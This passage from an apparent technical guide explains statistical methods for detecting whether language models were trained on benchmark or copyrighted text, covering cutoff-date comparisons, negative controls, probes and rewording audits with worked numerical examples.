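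The decline on the fill-in-the-blank questions is not proof of training either, because the new terms in newer papers are harder to guess anyway.

### Comparing models with different cutoffs

A second model can show how scores would have changed without the leak. In the invented example below, Model A's cutoff is the end of June 2024 and Model B's is the end of 2023.

| | Questions from January to June 2024 | Questions from July to December 2024 | Fall |
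|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62% | 50% | 12 points |
| Model B | 48% | 41% | 7 points |
| Difference in falls | | | 5 points |

Model B could not have trained on either set, so its 7-point fall must have another cause, such as harder questions. Subtracting that fall from Model A's leaves 5 points as the estimated effect of training. This method is called difference-in-differences. Model A's better overall performance does not affect the estimate, because only the changes enter the calculation.

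The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that if Model A had not trained on the earlier questions, its score would also have fallen by 7 points. Nobody can observe this directly, but an auditor can check whether the two models' scores move in parallel over a period that neither trained on, and whether using different control models gives similar results.

A weak control is especially risky because a model that scores 5% on the earlier questions cannot fall by 7 points. Subtracting its change would therefore attribute too much of Model A's fall to training. Zhang and Stadie give an example with a Qwen model whose forecasts were 0.060 better on older questions. The estimated effect of training was 0.020 with GPT-5 as the control, but 0.055 with the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo. Neither estimate was statistically significant.

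Many benchmarks have no suitable control group of models too old to have trained on them. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) found no such models for nine of the 11 benchmarks in a collection of 12 models. A larger collection of 69 models included a few, but all were old and weak. With these as the control, the estimated effect for GSM8K was +1.724 or −0.777, depending on the method of averaging over questions. The estimate was stable only for a benchmark released midway through the range of training cutoffs, where exposed and unexposed models overlapped in ability.

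### The check on LiveCodeBench

Zhang and Stadie also applied the method to 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, for which earlier work had documented contamination. They tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using models with later cutoffs, in 2025, as controls. The controls may have trained on any of the problems, but their access to the problems didn't change at the older models' cutoffs, so changes in their scores there show how difficulty changed. For each assumed cutoff, Zhang and Stadie took the problems within 160 days on either side and subtracted the controls' drop in score from the tested model's drop. The estimates below are in fractions of problems solved, with the estimate at each model's own cutoff in bold.

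| Assumed cutoff | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | **+0.090** | +0.017 |
| April 2024 | −0.050 | **+0.095** |
| May 2024 | −0.048 | +0.069 |
| July 2024 | −0.056 | −0.014 |
| September 2024 | −0.006 | −0.019 |
| December 2024 | −0.029 | +0.128 |

Only the two estimates in bold are statistically significant. The larger one for Claude in December 2024 is very imprecise because the window extends past the last problems in the set.

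A date-permutation test works much like the sign-flipping in the OLMo 2 experiment, except that the analyst shuffles the dates among the problems. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an estimate at least as large as the real dates do. Zhang and Stadie report p-values of 0.023 for GPT-4o and 0.017 for Claude. Shuffling the dates removes any gradual trend, so a low p-value alone could mean that the target and control models had different trends. That is less likely here because there were no significant jumps at the other dates.

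The method worked less well on newer models. GPT-5's estimate at its own cutoff was −0.119, significantly below zero. Training on a problem should not make a model worse at it, so GPT-5 and its controls probably had different trends. GPT-5 Mini and Kimi K2 showed no effect.

An analyst who has several models can shuffle the cutoffs among the models instead of shuffling the dates among the problems. Zhang and Stadie did this for four recent models on forecasting questions and found no sign that jumps occurred at the models' own cutoffs (p = 0.53).

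They did find a jump for GPT-5.5 when they used a better control: forecasts that earlier OpenAI models had made before the events happened, which could not contain leaked outcomes. GPT-5.5's advantage over those forecasts jumped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). The first comparison had shown a jump of only 0.034, perhaps because its control models, whose cutoffs were a month later, had memorised some of the same outcomes.

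### What can go wrong near the cutoff

**The stated cutoff may be wrong or vague.** Developers usually give a month, and for one Qwen model only a year. If the real date is different, the jump will appear elsewhere or blur. Researchers can check this by moving the assumed cutoff and seeing where the jump is largest. Roberts and colleagues suggest using such an analysis to test developers' stated cutoffs. DeepSeek-V3's LiveCodeBench scores had significant jumps at April and May 2024, but not at its documented cutoff in July. Zhang and Stadie suspect that solutions from that spring were spread through the training data, but an earlier real cutoff could produce the same pattern.

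**The developer may have added newer data in later training stages.** OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after its cutoff. Li and Flanigan describe a dataset on US monetary policy that came out after the GPT-3 models' cutoffs, but on which later versions did notably well. The dataset's creators had tested these models on it before publishing it, so OpenAI may have collected the questions from their queries. As *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) notes, a stated knowledge boundary does not show which documents were used in training. An auditor can check for later additions by looking for a second jump at the model's release. If the auditor tests a fixed version without web access, items written after its release cannot have been in any training stage.

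**Text dated after the cutoff may be older than it looks.** A news site may repost an article under a new date, or a contest may reuse a problem. Some supposed non-members are then members, which makes the jump at the cutoff smaller. An auditor can search dated web archives for long phrases from the later items and remove those with earlier copies. Forecasting questions have a similar problem when the outcome was practically certain before the cutoff. An auditor can find these cases by comparing each question's resolution date with the news at the cutoff.

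**The newest eligible items may have left little trace.** An event from the week before the cutoff has had little time to attract articles and discussion, and models memorise repeated text much better. The jump at the cutoff may therefore be small even if the developer trained heavily on text from a year earlier. Moving the assumed cutoff does not reveal this problem. Two better checks are to count copies by age, as Roberts and colleagues did on GitHub, and to repeat the analysis without the last few months before the cutoff. A larger estimate would suggest that thin coverage had hidden part of the effect, though this check requires extrapolating the fitted line further.

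**Difficulty may drift or change suddenly.** The fitted lines can account for a gradual drift but not for a new exam format introduced in the same month as the cutoff. Human difficulty ratings, a blind classifier and false cutoffs can help expose such changes. For GPT-5.5, false cutoffs gave jumps of up to 0.048 in size, so the estimate of 0.078 is weaker evidence than its confidence interval suggests. None of these checks can fix a comparison in which the source changes along with the date. *LongSocialBench* (2026) compares Stack Exchange threads from 2008 to 2018 with Hacker News threads from 2026. It finds no systematic advantage for the older threads, but a difference in difficulty between the two sites could have hidden one.

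**There may be too few items near the boundary.** arXiv receives more than 10,000 papers a month, but *SoK* says an auditor would struggle to find enough crime novels, for example. In *ORQA* (2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did as well or better on questions whose sources postdated their cutoffs, but there were only three such questions for GPT-5.4. An auditor should repeat the analysis with wider and narrower windows and report the smallest effect it could reliably detect. In Zhang and Stadie's first forecasting comparison, that effect was between 0.053 and 0.111 for the four models, so the test could easily have missed a jump of 0.052, the size their planted leak produced.

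## What do negative controls reveal about a test?

A negative control is a comparison in which training cannot have had an effect, so any effect found there is bias. Zhang and Stadie used one when they looked for a jump in scores at a false cutoff date. *Negative Controls* (2010), by Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, brought the idea into wide use in medical statistics. In one of its examples, older people who had the flu vaccine died less often during the flu season than those who hadn't. But they also died less often before the season began, when there was little flu to protect them from, and they went to hospital less often with injuries, which the vaccine doesn't prevent. Healthier people were probably more likely to get vaccinated, which would also explain part of the apparent protection during the flu season.

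### Control outcomes and control exposures

Injuries are a negative control outcome, which the exposure (here the vaccine) cannot affect. A negative control exposure cannot cause the outcome. For example, researchers who suspect that smoking in pregnancy lowers birth weight often look at the father's smoking too. The father's smoking has little direct effect on the baby, but it tends to go with the same income, diet and housing as the mother's. If it predicts low birth weight as strongly as the mother's smoking does, those circumstances are probably the cause.

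In a training-data test, the exposure is training on the suspect texts and the outcome is the model's score. An auditor can get a control outcome by running the same test on an older model, finished before the texts existed. If that model also scores the suspect set higher than the comparison set, training on the suspect texts cannot explain the gap. Oren and colleagues' question-order test failed this check when it flagged some MMLU files for GPT-2, which is older than the benchmark.

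In a control exposure, the auditor runs the same test on texts that were collected in the same way as the suspect set but are known to be absent from the training data. Zhao and colleagues did this with the blog posts that dataset inference wrongly flagged. The held-out arXiv papers in the OLMo 2 experiment served the same purpose, and Banaei and colleagues found that these papers' scores rose by more than the effect of training on a paper.

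A control must also share the bias that worries the auditor. Suppose the suspect articles date from 2019 and the comparison articles from 2024. The auditor splits the 2024 articles at random, compares the halves and finds no gap. This doesn't rule out a bias from the difference in dates, because both halves come from the same year. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 184 medical papers that used negative controls. Only 4.3% of those papers explained why the control should share the bias of the main comparison.

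Even a well-chosen control can show no gap when there is bias. The sample may be too small, or two biases may cancel, for instance if the suspect texts have simpler vocabulary but messier formatting. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) add in *Negative controls* that a small bias in the control can go with a large one in the main comparison. Bots and colleagues therefore advise researchers to decide beforehand what they will count as no effect and whether the control has enough data to detect an effect.

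### Subtracting the bias

It is tempting to use the control to correct the result as well. In an invented example, a model gives the suspect texts an average log-likelihood 0.10 higher than the comparison texts. An older model that could not have trained on either set shows a gap of 0.08. The estimated effect of training is then

0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02

This is the difference-in-differences calculation again, with two sets of texts in place of two periods. It requires what Penning de Vries and Groenwold call additive equi-confounding:

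gap the target model would have shown without training on the suspect texts = gap in the older model

The subtraction works as long as features such as simple vocabulary and familiar formatting have the same total effect on both models. Simple vocabulary can affect the older model more, for example, if familiar formatting affects it less by the same amount.

The condition can easily fail when the older model predates the texts. Suppose the suspect articles report events from 2021 and the comparison articles report events from 2023. The older model's training data ends in 2020 and the target model's in 2022. Simple wording gives both models a gap of 0.08. The target model also trained on thousands of other reports of the 2021 events, which adds 0.02 to its gap but not to the older model's. Subtracting one gap from the other therefore leaves 0.02 even if the developer never used the suspect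 articles. Using an older model costs less than training what Zhang and colleagues say an auditor needs, the same model without the text, but an older model usually differs from the target in much more than the missing text.

Differences in scale also distort comparisons between models, as they did with the weak control models at a training cutoff. For example, log-likelihoods per token are hard to compare between models that divide text into tokens differently.

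*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* gives a real example of two models that may not share a bias. It compares OLMo 2 and Pythia models of similar size on 747 sentences from six novels, and counts the exact copies of each sentence in both public training corpora. If training leaves a trace, OLMo 2 should predict a sentence better, relative to Pythia, when its own data contains relatively more copies. With each novel treated as a single point, the rank correlation for the models with about 7 billion parameters was −0.94, close to the −1 of a perfect relationship. Among sentences from the same novel, it was only −0.08.

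The sentences were identical for both models, but their difficulty may not have cancelled out, because the rest of one model's training data may have made it better than the other at predicting Melville's prose. If that model's data also happens to contain more copies of *Moby Dick*, this advantage will look like memorisation. Six novels are too few to rule out real memorisation of whole books, but an auditor who relied on the correlation between books would have greatly overstated the evidence.

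An auditor who doubts that the control's bias equals the benchmark's can instead assume that the two differ by no more than a stated limit. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) does this with control questions that were never published. In the invented example, a limit of 0.03 would put the effect of training between −0.01 and 0.05, before allowing for chance.

Bots and colleagues describe another approach, which uses many controls to estimate how much bias the method usually produces. One set of medical studies used 37 controls for one drug and 67 for another. An auditor could run the same test on 40 collections known to be absent from the training data. Suppose the bias in their gaps averages 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the suspect set's gap of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.01. Without correction, the gap is ten standard errors above zero. With it,

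z = (0.10 − 0.03) / √(0.04² + 0.01²) = 1.7

which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.045. This calibration assumes that the biases follow a normal distribution and that the 40 collections have the same range of biases as the suspect set. It also makes real training harder to detect.

Subtracting a single control can add noise as well. If both gaps in the first example have a standard error of 0.01 and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.01² + 0.01²), or about 0.014. The remaining 0.02 is then only 1.4 standard errors above zero. If the errors have a correlation of r, the standard error is

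0.01 × √(2(1 − r))

so the subtraction reduces noise only when r is above 0.5. Scoring the same texts with two similar models helps, because a text that is unusually hard for one is usually hard for the other. With r = 0.9, the standard error is 0.0045 and the same 0.02 is clearly above zero. However, a smaller standard error does nothing to make the biases equal.

### The paywalled O'Reilly books

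*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) tested whether OpenAI had trained its models on technical books from the publisher O'Reilly Media. The test used 34 books, divided into 13,962 passages of about 120 words. The publisher lets anyone read chapters one and four and the first 1,500 characters of every other chapter. The rest is behind a paywall, and OpenAI had no licence for it.

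Their test, DE-COP, is a multiple-choice quiz. The researchers give the model a real passage and three paraphrases written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ask which one appears word for word in the named book. They ask each question in all 24 possible orders, since models often favour a particular position, and record how often the model picks the original, which guessing would do 25% of the time.

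A high score alone does not suggest training. GPT-4o picked the original 78% of the time in books published after its training cutoff, apparently because it is good at telling human writing from a machine's paraphrase. The researchers therefore averaged the scores for each book and used AUC to measure how well these averages separated books published before each model's cutoff from later ones. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

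| Model | Training cutoff | AUC, paywalled text | AUC, free text | Original picked in later books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.82 (0.60 to 0.96) | 0.64 (0.36 to 0.93) | 78% |
| GPT-4o Mini | October 2023 | 0.56 (0.28 to 0.83) | 0.55 (0.20 to 0.84) | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | 0.54 (0.28 to 0.77) | 0.64 (0.39 to 0.86) | 31% |

This is a date split, but the quiz removes some of the usual bias. All four options describe the same things, so a new product name or a recent year in the passage doesn't give away the answer. Bias would remain only if the paraphrases of older books were easier to spot for some other reason. The team repeated part of the test with paraphrases from other models. GPT-4o's AUC was 0.85 with Gemma's paraphrases and 0.81 with Qwen's, compared with 0.74 with Claude's paraphrases of the same passages, so the result does not depend on Claude's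 style.

Rosenblat and colleagues also used GPT-4o Mini as a control for time. It has the same cutoff as GPT-4o and was tested on the same books, so if older books were simply easier, its AUC should have been high too. Its AUC was low, which is some evidence against a bias from dates. But the two models may not share that bias, because GPT-4o Mini is much worse at recognising human writing and so may be less sensitive to any change in style over time. It is also not a true negative control, because OpenAI could have trained it on the books as well, and as a smaller model it may have memorised less.

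GPT-3.5 Turbo could provide a stricter control. It could not have trained on books from either 2022 or 2024, so any gap between its scores on the two groups would come from bias in the test. But on books published after its cutoff, it picked the original only 31% of the time, which is close to guessing, so it might have shown no gap even if the test was biased.

The team also tried false cutoff dates. With dates before October 2023, GPT-4o's AUCs on individual passages were 0.53 to 0.58, compared with 0.635 at the real cutoff. Training would produce this pattern, but the interval for the real cutoff, 0.504 to 0.750, includes most of the AUCs from false dates. Some later false dates gave higher AUCs than the real one, so the researchers checked when the supposedly unseen books became available. O'Reilly had released parts of two of them before the cutoff. For example, nine of the 16 chapters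 of *Deciphering Data Architectures* were online by September 2023.

If OpenAI trained on these early releases, the true separation is probably larger than reported. Leaving out the other book, *Building Green Software*, raised GPT-4o's AUC on all passages from 0.79 to 0.86. But only five of the 24 books in the GPT-4o comparison came out after the cutoff, so that leaves just three fairly secure non-members. Even these are not certain, since GPT-4 was trained on some data from after its cutoff.

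The researchers also shuffled the "before" and "after" labels among the books 5,000 times. Only 1.4% of the shuffles gave an AUC as high as GPT-4o's 0.82 on paywalled text. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this check does not rule out a gradual trend, and neither did Zhang and Stadie's shuffled dates.

The team's own control gives reason not to read much into the higher AUC for paywalled text than for free text. When they compared the last free passage in each chapter with the first paywalled one, the free passages had the higher AUC, 0.80 against 0.74, though the difference was not significant. AUCs based on so few books can vary a lot. GPT-4o Mini had shown almost no recognition overall, yet its AUC on those same free passages was 0.79.

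GPT-4o's result is therefore suggestive evidence that OpenAI trained on text from these books, but it does not show where OpenAI got the text. All the books were in LibGen, a pirate library, but passages could also have come from quotations on other websites or from users who pasted them into ChatGPT. The researchers call their findings preliminary and disclose that one of the three, Tim O'Reilly, is the chief executive of O'Reilly Media and that the O'Reilly Foundation paid for part of the work.

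### Looking for familiarity inside a model

An auditor with access to a model's weights can look at its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a text. If training on a text changes these activations, a probe might detect the change. A probe is a simple classifier, here trained to tell suspect questions from comparison questions by their activations. Like dataset inference, it will use any difference between the two sets, whether or not training caused that difference.

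*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) tries to remove the ordinary differences with a negative control. The obvious control is a second classifier that uses only surface features, such as word counts and spelling patterns. The auditor would subtract its accuracy from the probe's and attribute the rest to familiarity. In simulations without contamination, this method wrongly reported contamination 3% of the time when the control classifier had 96 features and 99% of the time when it had 1,200. The control became less accurate because it had to learn more features from the same number of texts, so the auditor subtracted too little.

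Braun instead looks at how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. The first layer represents only the words, so a surface difference should already be visible there, while a sign of memorisation should appear deeper in the model. The test statistic is a weighted sum of the accuracies across layers, with weights that add up to zero, so any error that is the same in every layer cancels out.

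But surface differences can also become easier or harder to detect with depth. To measure this, Braun uses a placebo baseline. The auditor collects twice as many comparison questions as suspect ones and sets half of them aside. The auditor then splits comparison questions by some surface feature, so that the two groups are about as easy to tell apart at the first layer as the suspect and comparison sets are. None of these questions was in the training data, so any pattern across the layers must come from surface differences. The corrected statistic is

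sum over layers of weight × (accuracy on suspect versus comparison questions − accuracy on the placebo split)

One simulation had no contamination, but surface differences became easier to detect with depth. The uncorrected statistic gave false positives 72% of the time, while the corrected one did so 5% of the time.

Braun then applied the test to models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated with a random part of PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks. They left the rest out of the training data, so the two sets should differ only by chance. A classifier using surface features told the sets apart with 51% to 52% accuracy, close to guessing. Braun made four comparisons, pairing models trained on 7 or 50 copies of the questions with probes that saw either the whole record or only the opening question.

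| Copies in training | Text given to the model | p-value, baseline treated as exact | p-value, baseline's error included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Whole record | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Whole record | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 0.803 |

The p-value of 0.0075 suggests a detection, although it is odd that 7 copies would leave a clearer mark than 50. The p-values in the third column come from shuffling the "suspect" and "comparison" labels and refitting the probe each time. The placebo baseline stays fixed throughout, even though it is also an estimate and depends on a partly random split. When Braun recalculated the baseline with eight different splits, its standard deviation in this comparison was 1.31 times that of the shuffled results.

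If the two sources of error are independent, their combined standard deviation is √(1 + 1.31²), or about 1.65 times the one used in the first calculation. On a normal curve, a one-sided p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a result 2.43 standard deviations above the mean. Dividing 2.43 by 1.65 gives 1.47, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07, close to Braun's 0.0745. The errors are only approximately independent, because the baseline and the main comparison share some questions, and the eight splits give only a rough estimate of the extra error. Still, the apparent detection depended on treating the correction as exact.

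When the baseline's error was included, the probe did not detect contamination in any of the four comparisons, although the models had trained on every suspect question at least seven times. Oren and colleagues' order test had easily detected the 50 copies.

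## Does a lower score on rewritten questions show that a benchmark leaked?

An auditor can look for a leak without access to a model's token probabilities or weights by giving the model new versions of a benchmark's questions and checking whether its score falls. A model that memorised the published questions should do worse on the new ones. But the score may also fall because the new versions are harder for every model, and a model that learned the answers from a leak may still give them when the wording changes.

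Auditors either write fresh questions of the same kind and difficulty, or reword the published questions so that the answer stays the same.

### Fresh questions matched to the old ones

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, the best-known set of fresh questions, which was built to match the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. People wrote all the problems without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that took a set number of steps to solve, so that the mix of short and long solutions matched GSM8K's. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers, and large numbers are harder for models, so the team discarded some problems until the answers matched in size too. They kept the remaining 1,205 private at first.

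They checked the match in three ways:

- 19 people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five. They succeeded 21.83% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, so the new set may be slightly easier.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

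Only the last check concerns models, and it is probably weak because models that old solve so few problems of this kind that a difference in difficulty would barely change their scores.

In 2024, several families of models did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, by up to 8 percentage points. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. For a model that solves 80% of both sets, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so chance could explain a drop of one or two points but not one of eight. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that a family of chat models does 2% to 7% worse on GSM1k and describes this as a sign of possible contamination.

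Braun points out that memorisation, imperfect matching and overfitting to GSM8K's style could each explain a drop in score equally well, and suggests checking the matching independently by running a blind classifier on the two sets of questions.

Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of memorisation. Models that gave GSM8K's test questions a higher probability also tended to have larger drops (p = 0.03). But one of the models with the largest drops gave the questions a fairly low probability, and the Llemma models, whose developers had found a few GSM8K questions in the training data, showed almost no drop. The team suggests that some developers collected training problems similar to the benchmark's, or chose which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score. Either would inflate the score even if the developer never trained on the test questions.

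### Using other models to correct for difficulty

If the new questions are harder, other models should do worse on them too. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, use this to correct for difficulty. They test about 20 reference models on both versions, then rank the models by score on each version separately. They pair the scores at each rank, so the tenth-best score on the new version goes with the tenth-best on the original, and fit a smooth curve through the pairs. The curve converts a score on the new version into the score to expect on the original:

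inflation = actual score on the original − expected score on the original

In their example, a model scores 60% on the new version. The curve converts this to an expected score of 37% on the original, but the model scores 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. To get a p-value, they repeat the calculation many times with random resamples of both the questions and the reference models.

The method was tested on 61 models deliberately contaminated with half of a benchmark. It detected 98% of these models when the comparison questions were newly generated. When the comparison questions were reworded instead, it detected 89% of the 46 models that had trained on the original wording. Its estimates of score inflation correlated closely with the true inflation, measured using the unleaked half of each benchmark (r² = 0.94).

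Using newly generated questions for comparison, the method estimated that Mistral's public 7-billion-parameter model scored about 8 points too high on GSM8K. None of the reference models did significantly worse than expected on reworded questions.

The correction cannot detect inflation that all the reference models share. It also assumes that a change in the questions affects models of similar ability in the same way. When the researchers compared GSM8K with MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, Phi-2's GSM8K score appeared 39 points too high. They suspect the format was responsible. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, which Phi-2 had been heavily trained to do, while their MathQA test required it to choose an option immediately.

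Dekoninck and colleagues deliberately define contamination as inflated performance that does not carry over to similar questions, whatever caused it. This definition suits someone choosing between models, but the fact that a model meets it does not show that the developer trained on the benchmark.

### Rewording changes scores in clean models

Xiao and Cheng reanalysed the answers that the ConStat team had released. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most plausible ending to a passage, clean Llama 2 models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded questions. This gap was as large as the one in deliberately contaminated models. HellaSwag's wrong endings are designed to fool models, and rewording them apparently made the questions harder for clean and contaminated models alike.

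To correct for this, they took each contaminated model's gap and subtracted the gap of the clean model it was made from. The table shows the average remaining gap across four benchmarks, as a fraction of questions.

| What the model trained on | Original minus reworded, after correction |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's official training questions only | −0.012 |
| Test questions, one pass | +0.062 |
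| Test questions, standard settings | +0.187 |
| Test questions, higher learning rate | +0.226 |
| Reworded test questions | −0.091 |

The correction worked well for models that had trained on the original wording, but the reassuring result in the first row comes from only two models. The last row shows that a developer could evade the test by training on the reworded questions. Models trained this way scored higher on the reworded questions than on the originals, which reversed the expected gap. Comparing their scores on the reworded questions with their scores on newly generated ones exposed the leak, with a gap of 0.334.

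Rewriting can also make questions easier. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) reports that a clean model that answers questions about pictures scored 44.22% on the original questions and 52.01% on altered ones. If a leak had inflated the original score by less than 7.79 points, the score on the altered questions would still have been higher.

### Splitting the gap with unpublished questions

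An auditor seldom has a clean copy of the model, so in CleanScore Opoku and Banahene rely on their never-published control questions instead. They split the observed gap into two parts:

observed gap = effect of exposure + ordinary rewording gap

The observed gap is the model's accuracy on the published questions minus its average accuracy on two rewordings of each. The ordinary rewording gap is the gap the same model would have if it had not been trained on the questions. To estimate it, the researchers reword each control question twice under the same rules and measure the model's gap on those questions.

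Let m be the stated limit on how far this gap can be from the benchmark's ordinary gap. If G is the observed gap and C is the gap on the control questions, each with a lower and an upper confidence limit, the effect of exposure lies between

G_lower − C_upper − m and G_upper − C_lower + m

The lower end combines the smallest plausible observed gap with the largest plausible rewording gap, and the upper end does the reverse.

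Take Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on GSM8K. Its observed gap was 0.018 ± 0.035 and its control gap was 0.008 ± 0.049, both with 95% confidence. Either interval could miss its target, so for the combined result to have 95% confidence, each needs 97.5%. That widens them to ± 0.040 and ± 0.056. With m set at 0.02,

lower end = (0.018 − 0.040) − (0.008 + 0.056) − 0.02 = −0.106

upper end = (0.018 + 0.040) − (0.008 − 0.056) + 0.02 = +0.126

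Exposure to the published wording could therefore have lowered the model's score by as much as 11 points or raised it by as much as 13. Most of the uncertainty comes from the control questions, because there were only 60 of them, compared with 200 from the benchmark.

### The audit of five models

Opoku and Banahene fixed their questions and rules before auditing five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They drew 200 questions each from GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, and wrote 60 control questions for GSM8K and 40 for ARC-Challenge. They would report an advantage consistent with exposure only if zero fell outside both the interval for the observed gap and the interval for the effect of exposure with m set to 0.02.

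None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark met this rule. The observed gaps ranged from −0.025 to +0.045, and every interval included zero. Many GSM8K answers hit a length limit, up to 40.7% for one model, so the researchers repeated that part with a higher limit. One model's score on the published questions rose from 71% to 93%, but the gaps stayed small and the conclusion did not change.

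They also repeated the ARC audit, this time asking for the letter of the answer instead of picking the option whose text the model gave the highest probability. Two models did 8.8 points better on the first version of the control questions than on the rewordings, and both intervals excluded zero. A leak cannot explain this because nobody had published any version, so there is good reason to doubt that 0.02 is a generous enough limit. Also, a language model drafted the control questions and all the rewordings, whereas people wrote the benchmark questions, so the ordinary gaps for the two sets of questions need not be close.

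Uncertainty in the control gap also affects the estimated exposure effect. One model's control gap on ARC was −0.088, based on 40 questions. If the researchers had treated that figure as exact, they would have reported an exposure effect of between 5 and 15 points for that model.

### How large an advantage would the audit have caught?

The table shows how often the full rule detected artificial advantages added to the observed results. The rate for each setting comes from 4,000 reruns of the analysis.

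| Benchmark | Benchmark questions | Control questions | 10 points | 15 points | 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 60 (as run) | 5% | 23% | 58% |
| GSM8K | 200 | 200 | 13% | 54% | 91% |
| GSM8K | 800 | 200 | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| ARC | 200 | 40 (as run) | 11% | 34% | 64% |
| ARC | 200 | 200 | 36% | 86% | 100% |
| ARC | 800 | 200 | 87% | 100% | 100% |

The audit as run would therefore have missed a ten-point advantage at least nine times in ten. But when no advantage was added, the rule falsely flagged at most 0.4% of audits, provided the two ordinary gaps were within the stated limit.

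Dropping the control questions would make the audit far more sensitive. The interval for the observed gap alone detected a ten-point advantage in at least 96% of the simulations. But it would also produce false positives when the rewordings are harder than the originals. Opoku and Banahene measured this problem with a related test, which shuffles the labels "original" and "reworded" within each question. In their simulated audits of 200 questions with no leak, the test gave a false positive 32% of the time when the rewordings were 5 points harder and 69% of the time when they were 8.8 points harder.

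They have planned a larger audit, with 800 GSM8K questions and 900 control questions, but have not run it. In simulations, it detects a ten-point advantage at least 95% of the time for each of the five models.

### Deliberate leaks

Even a large audit of this kind measures only the advantage a model gets from the published wording. Opoku and Banahene tested how much of a leak's effect this advantage captures by contaminating four small models from different developers. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 records, including 100 of the audited GSM8K questions in their published wording, and held out the other 100 audited questions for comparison. They did not train on any of the rewordings.

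In the first run with a Qwen model, accuracy on the leaked questions rose from 46% to 61%. The same fine-tuning damaged the model's arithmetic in general, and accuracy on the other questions fell from 49% to 40%. The leak was therefore worth

(61 − 46) − (40 − 49) = 24 points

The same calculation gives 17.5 points on rewordings of the leaked questions, so an audit that compares the two versions would detect only the remaining 6.5 points.

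The next table gives averages over four runs of each model, which differed only in the random seed for training.

| Model | Gain on leaked wording | Gain on unseen rewordings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

On average, 76% of the gain (19.2/25.2; 95% interval 50% to 113%) carried over to wording the models had never seen. Comparing scores on original and reworded questions misses that part. A share above 100% would mean that the leak helped more on the rewordings than on the originals, as it apparently did for StableLM. An audit of that model would have shown a slightly lower score on the published wording, even though the leak had raised its accuracy by 18 points.

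It makes sense that training on the original questions also raises scores on the reworded ones, because the rewordings keep every number and the answer. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) had already shown transfer in the other direction. Its models trained on rephrased test questions and then matched GPT-4's scores on three benchmarks.

The 76% may not apply to large commercial models. All four models were small, and the researchers leaked the questions through short, concentrated fine-tuning. Part of OLMo's gain was also protection from damage, since its score on the unleaked questions fell 34 points in its first run. In an earlier trial with two even smaller models, the gap between scores on original and reworded questions clearly widened in only one.

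### The failed ARC experiment and its repair

The first attempt to repeat this on ARC, with StableLM, failed. The leaked records listed the options and ended with the letter of the correct answer. After fine-tuning, accuracy fell by 18 points on the leaked questions and rose by 4 on the other questions.

The leak's format did not suit the scoring. The researchers scored this test by the probability of each option's text and never showed the model a list or any letters, so learning the right letter could not help it. Instead, the model had learned to favour whichever option came first in the list, and it picked that option 68% of the time on the leaked questions. The training loss had fallen from 1.01 to 0.16, which looked like successful memorisation. The team discovered the problem only because they had required in advance that the leak raise accuracy on the leaked wording by at least 5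 points before they drew any conclusion about rewordings.

For the second attempt, they leaked each question followed by the text of its correct answer. Scores rose by 49 points on the leaked wording and 51 on the rewordings, so an audit would have found a gap of −2 points and no sign of a leak. The rewordings had changed only the question, so the memorised answer was still among the options.

The researchers then reworded the options too. The gain on these versions averaged about 20 points over four runs, compared with 48 points on the leaked wording. An audit that reworded everything would therefore have detected about 28 of those 48 points. In a run without any leak, the corresponding figures were all within 2 points of zero, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the gains.

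These results come from one model with 1.6 billion parameters, and no person had checked the fully reworded questions. The team had promised to run no more ARC experiments after the first one, whatever its outcome. They disclose that they broke this promise and explain why, but a strict reader may still discount the later results. The mechanism is plausible enough on its own that anyone who rewords a multiple-choice benchmark should change the options as well as the questions.

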